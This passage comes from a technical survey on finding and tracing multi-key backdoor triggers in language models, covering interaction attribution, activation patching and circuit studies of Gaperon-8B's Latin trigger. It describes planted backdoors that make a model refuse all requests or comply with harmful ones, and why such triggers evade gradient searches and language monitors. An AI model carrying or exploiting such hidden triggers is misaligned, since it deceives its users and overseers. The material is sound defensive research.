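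ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. Total computing time fell less, by a factor of about three for a small sentiment model and five for a larger image-and-text model. The experiments used $\alpha\, n\log_2 n$ masks, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8, which is about 4,900 to 19,700 masks for a 300-word prompt, compared with 35,328 for SPEX at $b=8$. With that many masks, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model.

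ProxySPEX computes interactions from trees fitted to the model, so they can be wrong wherever the trees differ from the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduce ProxySHAP, which corrects for this by also estimating the interactions in the difference between the model and the trees. ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. But the correction gets noisier for larger interactions, because the bound on its variance grows as $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of masks, where $n$ is the number of features in the input and $k$ is the number in the interaction. They recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. If the trees have missed a strict trigger, the difference appears only on masks that keep every feature of the trigger, so the correction also depends on sampling some of those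 masks.

### Three words or nine tokens

The following is a derivation, not a reported experiment. Suppose a prompt contains a strict AND of $k$ keys and no other word affects the output. Since $m_i=\frac12\left(1-(-1)^{m_i}\right)$, multiplying out the product of the keys gives

$$\prod_{i\in K}m_i=\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{T\subseteq K}(-1)^{|T|}\,(-1)^{\sum_{i\in T}m_i},$$

where $K$ is the set of keys. The single Möbius coefficient of the AND thus becomes $2^k$ Fourier coefficients, all of size $2^{-k}$. A function can be as sparse as possible in one representation and far from sparse in the other.

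Gaperon-8B has a Latin trigger of three words, or nine tokens. This example assumes that the model needs every part of it. With words as features, there are 8 coefficients of size 1/8, and a mask that hides each feature with probability ½ leaves the whole trigger intact 1 time in 8 on average. With tokens as features, there are 512 coefficients of size 1/512, and the trigger stays intact 1 time in 512. Estimating a token coefficient by averaging over random masks would therefore take $64^2=4{,}096$ times as many masks as estimating a word coefficient, given the same relative precision and background noise.

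The three-word version suits SPEX. In each of the three collections, the eight coefficients have a 97% chance of all landing in different bins. No coefficient involves more than three features, so the code can tolerate at least two misread signs for each.

The usual settings fail for a trigger of nine tokens. Nine strings of 8 bits can't all be linearly independent, so some group of the keys must have strings that XOR to zero. Take any set of keys, add the keys from this group that it lacks, and remove the ones it already has, and the result is another set in the same bin. Every coefficient of the trigger therefore shares its bin with at least one other of the same magnitude, but the decoding requires coefficients that are alone in their bins. Also, 130 of the 512 coefficients belong to sets of six or more keys, which the guarantee for $t=5$ doesn't cover. Raising $b$ to 12 and $t$ to 9 would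 mostly fix both problems, but it would take about 1.2 million runs for 1,000 features.

Even if SPEX's Fourier decoding fails, the outputs it collects may still be enough to identify the key tokens. On average, about 84 of its 43,008 masks keep all nine key tokens, and the behavior appears on exactly those masks. An irrelevant token is present in about half of them. If the masks are random and independent, the chance that an irrelevant token is present in all of 20 such masks is about one in a million, so comparing the masks that produce the behavior would find the keys.

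Leave-one-out would need even fewer runs, only 1,001, and it gives each key of a strict AND the full score. Interaction methods are more useful for working out the rule once a first pass has narrowed the list. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this on larger inputs by selecting features with high individual scores and computing interactions only among those. For nine suspected keys, 512 runs cover every combination, though the first pass can still miss redundant words.

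An experiment on a model's internal parts also suggests that a simple first pass can work well. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that a model uses for arithmetic. A method that ignored interactions did about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500, although ProxySPEX normally gets ten times as many runs as it had here.

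Grouping tokens into words, or words into messages, reduces both $k$ and $n$. Suppose a ten-message conversation has one key in each of two messages. With messages as features, the trigger is an AND of two, and the investigator can test all 1,024 masks, then split up only the two messages that matter. But if both keys are in the same message, the trigger looks like it has one key, and the conjunction appears only after that message is split. Deleting whole messages can also disturb a trigger that depends on the turn number.

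### Where the subset assumption holds and fails

An AND satisfies the assumption behind ProxySPEX perfectly, because every subset of its keys has a coefficient of the same size. Parity is the opposite case. If the behavior appears when an odd number of $k$ words are present, the function is

$$\frac12-\frac12(-1)^{\sum_{i\in K}m_i}.$$

Apart from the constant, the parity function's only Fourier coefficient belongs to the full set of $k$ words and has size ½. SPEX can find it easily as long as $k$ is at most 5. A decision tree has trouble even with its first split, because under random masking the average output is ½ whether or not any particular word is present. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by showing that boosted trees did poorly on artificial functions built from ten random sets of five features without their subsets.

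Pairwise indices can also miss parity. Aghilar and colleagues prove that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap can give every pair a score of zero for an XOR of three inputs when hidden inputs are replaced by random values. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair ¼ or −¼, which suggests pairwise effects that don't exist.

A nine-token AND can satisfy the assumption and still be hard for ProxySPEX. Of 19,700 masks, only about 38 would keep the whole trigger. Butler and colleagues tried trees with a maximum depth of 3 or 5 and trees with no depth limit. A tree of depth 5 uses at most five features on any path, and no sum of such trees can reproduce an AND of nine, so only the unlimited trees could represent the trigger.

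Faithfulness scores might not reveal the failure. Suppose the trigger moves the output by 1, and other words cause ordinary variation with a standard deviation of 0.2. Because so few masks leave the trigger intact, an explanation that captured all the ordinary variation but missed the trigger would still explain about 95% of the total variation. An investigator should therefore also check the explanation on the full prompt and on versions with a single key removed.

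The signs of the coefficients matter as well as their sizes. Apart from the constant, an OR of $k$ words has coefficients of the same size as an AND. The non-constant coefficients of an OR are all negative, while those of an AND alternate in sign with the size of the set. An AND and an OR therefore look the same in a list of the largest interactions that omits signs.

These methods also can't find an interaction that the choice of output measure has removed. SPEX explains generated text on a log-probability scale. If two words each multiply the response's probability by 1,000, their effects add on that scale, so no interaction appears. Scores calculated on the probability itself would show the conjunction.

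### No direct test on planted triggers

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply SPEX, ProxySPEX or another interaction index to a planted trigger with several known keys. These methods have been tested on ordinary language tasks and artificial functions, so how well they would explain a real conjunctive backdoor is still unknown.

The closest result concerns the interaction between a trigger and poisoned weights, rather than between the keys of a trigger. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) compares a clean and a backdoored model, each with and without the trigger, and measures how far the output shifts toward the attacker's response. At least 86.6% of the total shift came from the interaction, so neither the trigger nor the poisoned weights had much effect without the other. Any working backdoor should show this, whether its trigger has one key or several.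 The experimenter would have to add and remove the keys separately to learn how they combine.

Even a successful test would apply only to diagnosis, where the input already contains the full trigger. In a search, masking a clean input cannot reveal a key that the input lacks. If a prompt contains only eight of a strict trigger's nine keys, the behavior stays off under all 43,008 masks of a SPEX run, and the trigger contributes nothing to any coefficient of any order. Second differences can help a search only if the investigator inserts candidate words in pairs.

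## Tracing a conjunction through the model's components

Changing the words in a prompt can show that a model needs two of them together, but not where the network combines information about them. To find where this happens, researchers change activations at attention heads, MLP layers or SAE latents. The arithmetic of AND and OR applies to these components as it does to words.

### The two directions of activation patching

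Activation patching starts with two similar prompts, one that produces the behavior and a corrupted version that does not. (Papers on patching call the first prompt "clean", even though for a backdoor it contains the trigger.) The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations. The experimenter then repeats one of the runs, replacing a single component's activation with its value from the other run, and measures how the output changes.

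Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions of patching test different things. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the triggered run to test whether the behavior needs that component. Denoising copies an activation from the triggered run into the corrupted run to test whether that component is enough to restore the behavior. Noising is therefore leave-one-out applied to components, and denoising is add-one-in.

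Suppose component C combines components A and B, and only C affects the output directly. The table shows what happens when the experimenter patches one component at a time.

| Component patched | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | behavior stops | no effect | no effect | behavior returns |
| B | behavior stops | no effect | no effect | behavior returns |
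| C | behavior stops | behavior returns | behavior stops | behavior returns |

Under AND, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. Restoring C works because its saved value comes from a run in which A and B were both intact, so it contains their combined result.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising flags both words, the head, and the neuron, while denoising flags only the neuron.

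The disagreement between noising and denoising is useful for studying a conjunctive trigger. Noising identifies the components that the behavior depends on, including those that handle a single key, while denoising identifies components that come after the keys are combined. An experimenter who used only denoising could easily conclude that the components for the separate keys play no part.

The results also depend on what the corrupted prompt leaves out. If it lacks only the second of two keys, the components that handle the first key have nearly the same activations in both runs, so patching them changes almost nothing. Denoising can find the components for the second key, because the first key is already in the prompt. The choice of baseline affects input scores in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using this effect deliberately, by corrupting "Nobel" in one set of prompts and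 "Peace" in another to learn which component depends on which word.

Redundancy makes noising less reliable. In some circuits, a backup head takes over when the experimenter disables the usual one, so the two heads act as an OR. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% was still visible, but the disabled head looked much less important than it was.

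### Sorting connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine noising and denoising to classify the connections in a circuit, the part of the network responsible for a behavior. They distinguish AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which sum separate contributions from their inputs. They find one circuit by noising and another of the same size by denoising. A connection that appears only in the noising circuit counts as AND, one only in the denoising circuit as OR, and one in both as ADDER.

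This is a coarse version of the second difference, since it records only whether the noising and denoising effects are large, not their signs. The two effects of an XOR are large but opposite in sign, so this rule would label its connections ADDER.

Chen and colleagues tested the classification on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Removing two AND connections into the same component changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR connection changed it little, and removing two ADDER connections changed it clearly more than removing one. The labels predict these patterns, but the check relies on the same kind of intervention that produced the labels.

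Chen and colleagues then compared whole circuits on three language tasks. Deleting a circuit found with both noising and denoising damaged the model's performance more than deleting an equally large circuit found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed fewer important components. When the circuits performed the tasks alone, the combined and noising versions did about equally well, and both did better than the denoising version. They acknowledge that this makes the method's advantage hard to demonstrate.

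Noising alone already finds every input of an AND, so for a strict trigger, the main gain from adding denoising is the AND label. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, many ADDER connections are mislabeled as AND, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits the same size.

In GPT-2 small, AND gates usually joined components with different functions, while OR gates joined components with the same function. One AND gate fed an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. The gate required input from both a head that detects repeated tokens and a head that carries information about the previous token. A backdoor might similarly combine a separate detector for each key, but Chen and colleagues did not study backdoors.

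Some search algorithms can make an AND of two inputs look like a rule with only one. A greedy search in the denoising direction first restores A. The behavior doesn't change, so the search drops A from the circuit but leaves it restored. When the search then restores B, the behavior returns, so it keeps B. The finished circuit contains only whichever input the search restored second.

### Why first-order shortcuts inherit the problem

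Patching every component separately takes one run per component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single gradient calculation. If $x_i$ is a component's activation in the triggered run and $\tilde x_i$ its activation in the corrupted run, the estimated effect of noising it on the output $L$ is

$$(\tilde x_i-x_i)^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

The denoising estimate swaps the two runs and takes the gradient in the corrupted run. Replacing the activation with zero gives gradient times activation, except for the sign.

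Chen and colleagues built a tiny transformer that shows how this affects AND and OR gates. Two heads each add 1 to a total $x$ when active, so $x=2$ when both are active and $x=0$ when neither is. The AND gate outputs $\max(0,x-1)$ and the OR gate outputs $1-\max(0,1-x)$.

| Gate | Slope at $x=2$ (both heads active) | Slope at $x=0$ (neither head active) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |

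The gradient at $x=2$ therefore identifies both heads of the AND and neither head of the OR, and the gradient at $x=0$ does the opposite. Greedy search would keep one head of the gate it handles badly, but the gradient misses both because it measures each head's effect with the other held fixed.

Even the favorable direction can fail if the gate is steep. Suppose the AND is a smooth step, $\sigma(10(x-1.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Switching off one head lowers $x$ from 2 to 1 and the output from 0.993 to 0.007, but the gradient at $x=2$ predicts a drop of only 0.07. The gradient is small because the function is nearly flat there, which is the same problem that misleads input gradients.

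A first-order estimate can't reveal an interaction. Its predicted effect of changing two components together is always the sum of its predicted effects of changing each one, so the predicted second difference is zero whatever the network computes. Comparing estimates from the two runs, as Chen and colleagues do, can suggest a gate, but neither estimate can do so alone.

### Attribution graphs and attention

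An attribution graph is a more detailed map of how a model produced one output. In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the nodes are mostly latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a network related to the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. An edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

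where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The edges into a latent add up exactly to its input, before a threshold determines whether it becomes active.

This addition works only if each latent's effect on the next is linear. Attention is not linear, because the attention weights depend on the activations. Ameisen and colleagues therefore fix the attention weights at their values on the prompt. The graph then shows what information the heads moved, but not why they read from one position instead of another.

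Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show that the model read from that position because "Aunt" came before it. They say such omissions make the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

A graph can also hide a conjunction formed in an MLP layer. Suppose two keys each send an input of 1 to a latent. The latent computes AND if its threshold is 1.5 and OR if it is 0.5, but on a prompt with both keys, the graph shows the same two edges in either case. Conditions that require something to be absent are harder still to trace, because by default the graphs include only active latents. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names to find latents for declining to answer, which are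 switched off by information about familiar names.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the missing explanation of attention. When a head decides how strongly one position should read from another, it first computes a score from the two residual-stream vectors. In attention terminology the reading position is the query and the other is the key, which has nothing to do with the keys of a trigger. If an SAE writes the first vector as $\sum_i a_iu_i$ and the second as $\sum_j b_jv_j$, the score is

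$$\sum_{i,j}a_i b_j\;u_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j,$$

plus terms for biases and for what the SAE fails to reproduce. The matrix $W_{QK}$ comes from the head's own weights.

Each term is the product of one latent at the reading position and one at the source position, so it is zero if either is inactive. This makes it a two-way interaction in the same sense as $ab$. The method computes these interactions directly from the activations and weights, without sampling masks.

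One of the worked examples depends on this kind of combination. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found one group of heads whose scores rose when the color fitted the fruit and another whose scores rose when it did not. Together, the yellow and banana latents raised the scores of the first group and lowered those of the second. Boosting a "red" latent and suppressing a "yellow" one at the inputs to these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

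In the earlier Aunt Sally example, one of the relevant pairs involved latents for the name of an aunt or uncle at the position of "Sally". Removing those latents only from the attention scores of selected heads (between 3% and 10% of all heads) made the model suggest common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

The method explains an attention score, but a head's attention weight also depends on the scores of competing positions. The number of latent pairs grows with the product of the numbers of latents on the two sides. A trigger with many keys would need several pairwise products of keys across heads or layers. A conjunction could also arise in an MLP layer, after the last position has read each key separately. No attention score would then contain a product of the two keys. Kamath and colleagues did not apply the method to a backdoor.

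### The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B

The most complete circuit study of a multi-token trigger concerns the three Latin words, nine tokens in all, that make Gaperon-8B switch from English to French. In May 2026, Kulumba and colleagues traced the switch through the model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They appended the trigger to 100 English prompts and made corrupted versions by replacing the embeddings of the nine tokens with random noise. Their output measure, LD, was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. The recovery from restoring a component is

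$$\text{recovery}=100\times\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Restoring all nine trigger positions recovered nearly all of the French preference, even at layer 0. Restoring only the last position had almost no effect in the earliest layers but became increasingly effective between layers 3 and 7. The information therefore starts out spread over the nine tokens and reaches the last position over layers 3 to 7.

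Attention heads have to move information about the trigger between token positions. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, no head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the trigger tokens were scrambled, all 128 heads had effects near zero. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that many heads assemble the trigger together.

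These small effects come from denoising, which underestimates the importance of each input to an AND. If the later layers respond only when several heads contribute together, restoring a single head should have little effect. The 3% figure is therefore consistent with both many small contributions that add up and a few contributions that the model needs together. Noising the same heads would help distinguish the two cases, since corrupting one necessary head in a triggered run should remove much of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues report only denoising results for these heads.

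The trigger information became hard to recognize once it had reached the last position. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from an activation whether the text is French or English. The probes recognized ordinary French at every layer but classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers. Yet replacing the last position's activation with its corrupted value at any layer stopped the switch to French.

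Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's ordinary direction for French, but their direct test did not confirm this. The French direction was consistent across sentences only in layers 0 to 5, so the layers where the signal was best hidden had no stable direction for it to be orthogonal to. The evidence that the signal was present comes from the patching experiments, which show that the probes missed something the model relied on.

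Most of the conversion into French happened at the end. Restoring the MLP in layer 31 alone recovered about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 contributed the next most, at 22%, but its contribution varied greatly between prompts, and follow-up experiments didn't establish what this attention does. MLPs in layers 5 to 30 had negative effects when restored individually. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these effects to the mismatch between a restored component and its corrupted surroundings, not to suppression of French.

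The experiments that corrupted the last position also suggest that the trigger has no other route through the model. In the late layers, this partly follows from the architecture, because the model computes its next token from the last position alone. Corrupting that position would also be a poor way to repair the model, since it could produce nonsensical text.

Some results depended on how the experimenters corrupted the trigger. Random noise caused broken output, such as repeated characters or bits of code, in 6 of the 10 cases they inspected. Replacing the trigger tokens with common English words gave nearly the same results as noise for the late layers, but not for layer 3. There, restoring the last position recovered 47% of the effect with the English words and only 1% with noise. Kulumba and colleagues explain that noise leaves the later heads with unusable inputs, so those heads can't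 finish assembling the trigger. The evidence that an early assembly stage exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact layer where it begins.

The word-order test led Kulumba and colleagues to propose that the model first assembles each Latin word and then adds the three results. This sum would be an AND if a high threshold followed it, but not otherwise. All of their corrupted prompts disrupted the whole trigger. Replacing one Latin word at a time would show which heads carry which word, and whether losing one word eliminates the signal or only weakens it.

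### Heads that respond to the trigger

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads that respond to Gaperon's triggers with the heads that ordinarily encode a text's language in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, each with one trigger for French and one for German. To isolate each trigger's effect, they replaced the trigger with fake Latin phrases of the same length. To find the ordinary language heads, they compared English texts with their translations.

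For each language and model, Lasnier and colleagues took the ten heads with the largest effects in each comparison. The number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten, which is far more than chance would produce. They conclude that the triggers work through the model's existing language circuitry instead of a separate circuit.

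The evidence for the overlap is stronger than the evidence that the shared heads matter causally. Disabling these heads made the models much worse at predicting German text, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models because they trained on so much of it.

Their results place the trigger's formation between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, in agreement with those of Kulumba and colleagues. But the heads that overlapped most strongly for French in the 8-billion-parameter model were in layers 27 and 30, long after that stage. Reuse of these heads is evidence of how the model produces French, but it provides little evidence of how the model combines three Latin words. The fake phrases changed the entire trigger at once, so this comparison could not separate the effects of the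 individual words either.

### Latents that detect the trigger without controlling it

In *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), the same research group trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon models to break the signal into smaller parts. They first looked for latents active on triggered prompts but inactive on translation requests and ordinary text. They then tested whether these latents controlled the behavior by removing them from triggered prompts and adding them to English prompts without the trigger.

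At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found latents that detected the trigger almost perfectly in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The intervention results differed across these three sites. The table shows the best result at each site across several autoencoders, with 100 prompts per test.

| Site of the latents | French rate after adding one | Fall in French rate after removal | German rate after adding one | Fall in German rate after removal |
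|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP output | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

Being active on the trigger was evidently not enough to control the behavior. For French, latents in the residual stream could both stop the switch and start it. For German, removing latents stopped the switch, but adding one never started it. An input to an AND behaves this way, with a leave-one-out effect near the maximum and an add-one-in effect of zero. Antoun and colleagues suggest instead that the model saw too little German in training for one added direction to make it write German.

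A first-order score was misleading at layer 31. Antoun and colleagues ranked latents by gradient times activation, using the difference between French and English logits as the output. Three latents ranked among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of triggered prompts, but adding any of them to ordinary prompts produced French at most 3% of the time. Removing all three did not reduce the French rate on triggered prompts, which went from 71% to 77%.

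These latents were also poor trigger detectors, because they were often active on text without the trigger. Antoun and colleagues interpret them as signs that the model has already settled on French. A latent can rank high because it contributes more to the logit difference than most others do, yet still contribute too little to change the language of a whole continuation. Reaching the top 20 on at least half of the prompts was also not a demanding test, since 105 of the 130 candidate latents they ranked across both model sizes did so.

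The controls did not include prompts with only one or two of the Latin words. A latent that appears to detect the complete trigger might therefore respond to just one of them.

### Removing the heads behind a backdoor

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the attention heads responsible for three backdoors, each trained into both Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One made the model mislabel news stories, one made it refuse every request when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024", and one made it comply with harmful requests containing "SUDO". They averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, substituted that average into runs without the trigger, and measured how much more likely the backdoored response became. They then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero on triggered prompts.

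The table shows how often the backdoor still worked.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, wrong label | 100.0% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful requests | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal | 100.0% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
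| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, removing about 3% of the heads cuts the success rate by more than 90%. That holds for two of the six combinations, both in Llama-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal backdoor still worked on 90.6% of prompts after 32 heads were removed.

The direction of the search may explain part of this. Yu and colleagues selected heads by denoising, which favors components that can promote the behavior by themselves. These are often redundant, so removing a few should have little effect. The wrong-label backdoor in Llama-2-7B fits this account because its success rate barely changed after 8 heads were removed and collapsed after 16. Heads that the backdoor needs but that cannot start it alone would rank low, even though removing one of them might stop it. Ranking the heads again by noising would test this.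 The ablation results also lack a comparison with randomly chosen heads, which would show how much of each fall comes from general damage to the model.

Yu and colleagues added the average outputs of the top 32 heads together to make a single vector with more control over the behavior. Inserting it at the best layer, without any trigger in the prompt, raised the success rate from 0% to between 27% and 100%, depending on the model and backdoor. Subtracting it from triggered runs lowered the rate to between 0% and 56%. Random vectors built in the same way had much weaker effects. The vector seems to represent the state of a model that has already recognized the trigger. Because it can switch the behavior on without the trigger words, it can't be used to determine which words the model requires or how the model combines them.

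### What circuits add to a diagnosis

Finding the keys in a triggered prompt takes more work with circuit analysis than with leave-one-out. But the Gaperon experiments also show the layers where the trigger forms, and that a monitor watching for French would miss it there. They identify some latents that an operator could remove to stop the switch and others that would be useful only for detection. None of the experiments establishes whether the three words form an AND.

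To address that question, an experimenter could run prompts with both keys, each key alone, and neither, then compute the second difference of a latent's activation instead of the output's. This is zero for a latent that responds to one key regardless of the other, and large for a latent that activates only when both are present. The earliest layer with large values would be a candidate for where the model combines the keys. Normalization and attention produce small interactions almost everywhere, so the experimenter would need to compare these values with those for pairs of irrelevant words. Noising the candidate latents in the prompt with both keys would then show whether the behavior depends on them.

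All of this tracing requires knowing the trigger. Kulumba, Lasnier, Antoun, Yu and their colleagues knew it from the start and used it to build the triggered prompts, choose the corrupted ones and decide which output to measure. An investigator with only ordinary prompts has no triggered run to copy activations from. Patching between two ordinary prompts can trace how the model answers them, but if the trigger is strict, the component that joins the keys stays inactive in both.

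## Why an unseen combination is hard to search for

An investigator who has no triggered input can still guess the trigger. Whether guessing works depends on how many candidates there are and whether a partly correct guess produces a measurable change.

### Counting the candidates

SmolLM2-360M, a small open language model, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted phrases of several tokens in it and calls the space of possible phrases astronomically large. That vocabulary allows about 2.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens and about $10^{42}$ nine-token sequences, the length of the Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B.

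A greedy search avoids most of these candidates if each correct key raises the behavior a little. It tries every token in the first position, keeps the best one, then does the same for each later position. For nine keys, that takes 9 × 49,152 trials. The table assumes 1,000 trials a second.

| Keys | All sequences | Time to try them all | Greedy trials, if each key helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,152 | 49 seconds | 49,152 |
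| 2 | 2.4 billion | 28 days | 98,304 |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3,800 years | 147,456 |
| 9 | 1.7 × 10⁴² | 5 × 10³¹ years | 442,368 |

If a trigger has no effect until its last token is in place, all the candidates for the first position score the same, and the greedy search has to pick one arbitrarily. The chance of picking eight correct tokens in a row this way is about one in $3\times10^{37}$.

Partial credit also has to stand out from noise. If the scores of irrelevant tokens vary like a normal distribution, the highest of 49,152 scores will typically be about four standard deviations above the average, so a key with a smaller effect can easily rank below it. Keeping several candidates at each step helps. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept 20 while searching for the trigger "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" alone ranked among the top five single tokens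 in all five of their poisoned models, so the search could build on that word.

The table assumes that each trial tests one sequence. If the keys work anywhere in a prompt and in any order, one long prompt can test many combinations at once. A prompt that lists the whole vocabulary contains every key. If the behavior appeared, the investigator could find the shortest opening stretch of the list that still produces it. The last item in that stretch must be a key. Finding each key this way takes about 16 runs, or about 144 for nine keys.

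This shortcut fails if the trigger depends on position or on neighboring tokens. In Gaperon-8B, shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries nearly disabled the trigger, so a list of single tokens would probably not work there. The shortcut also fails if the trigger requires a word to be absent, because the full list contains that word.

Researchers can sample candidate triggers from the model itself, since training on poisoned text makes the model more likely to produce such text. But when Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 unprompted samples from a model with a backdoor involving obsession with Harry Potter, only one was related to the backdoor. That sample asked about a book title without sounding obsessive, so it would not have triggered the behavior.

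### Gradients at a clean input

A gradient could in principle replace thousands of trials by showing which changes to the input would raise the behavior. For an AND of $k$ keys, the gradient with respect to key $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,(x_1x_2\cdots x_k)=\prod_{j\ne i}x_j.$$

The gradient with respect to a key is zero unless all the other keys are present. At an input with no keys, a correct key therefore has the same gradient as an irrelevant word. If the output were instead the average of the $k$ keys, every key would have a gradient of $1/k$ at every input.

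Some trigger searches start from a blend of all tokens in each position, so that every key is slightly present. With nine positions and equal weights over 49,152 tokens, the gradient for a correct token is 1/9 under the average, but $49{,}152^{-8}$, or about $3\times10^{-38}$, under the AND. The AND gradient is close to the smallest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can store at full precision.

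A trained network may not compute a plain product, in which case the choice of output measure matters. Suppose the probability of the hidden response is $\sigma(10(x-8.5))$, where $x$ is the number of keys present and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With no keys, the slope of the probability is about $10^{-36}$, but the slope of its natural logarithm is 10. Someone who knows the hidden response could follow that slope to the trigger. If the network instead has a hard threshold, such as $\max(0,\,x-8)$, the slope is exactly zero for $x < 8$, and taking the logarithm doesn't help.

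Gradient searches can also fail on triggers that involve no conjunction. In *ToxScreen*, they never recovered the planted trigger, even when it was a single token, and instead found strings that made the model misbehave by other means. A failed gradient search is therefore weak evidence that a trigger has several keys.

### What the parity results cover

The best-known theorem about uninformative gradients comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. They train a network to compute a parity: whether a hidden subset of $d$ input bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. There are $2^d$ possible subsets. If the subset is chosen at random and the inputs are uniformly random, the variance of the training gradient across subsets is at most

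$$\frac{G^2}{2^d},$$

where $G$ bounds the typical size of the network's own gradient. The bound holds for any architecture, with squared loss or certain classification losses. At any given setting of the weights, the gradient is thus almost the same whichever subset is correct. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer made no progress beyond chance at around 30 bits.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the theorem doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot learn parities. A suitable algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual random inputs.

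For a trigger search, the larger limitation is that the theorem covers only gradients with respect to the weights of a network in training. An investigator takes gradients with respect to the inputs of a finished model. The theorem mainly affects the attacker, who cannot plant a rule through ordinary training if that training fails to learn it.

An AND is also easier to learn than a parity, because smaller subsets of its keys carry some signal. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) proves that certain networks can efficiently learn functions whose large interactions build on smaller ones by adding one feature at a time. In an experiment with 30 inputs, a network failed to learn a parity of ten of them, but the same network easily learned the sum of that parity and a chain of smaller parities leading up to it.

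An AND has such a chain, but its Fourier coefficients halve with each added key, so the guarantee weakens quickly. The theorem also assumes uniformly random inputs, which rarely contain every key of a long AND. An attacker can make the trigger easier to learn by putting many triggered examples in the training data, but an investigator searching for the trigger has no such examples to work from.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, generalizes the link between learning a trigger rule and planting it. If the model gets the rule only from the labels of poisoned examples, then the training procedure that plants the rule is also a procedure for learning it. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure.

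Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the backdoored models classified new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, both sets of models stayed near 50%, although the backdoored models had memorized many of their training examples. But the defender's labeled examples included triggered inputs, which someone searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

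### Undetectable and defendable backdoors

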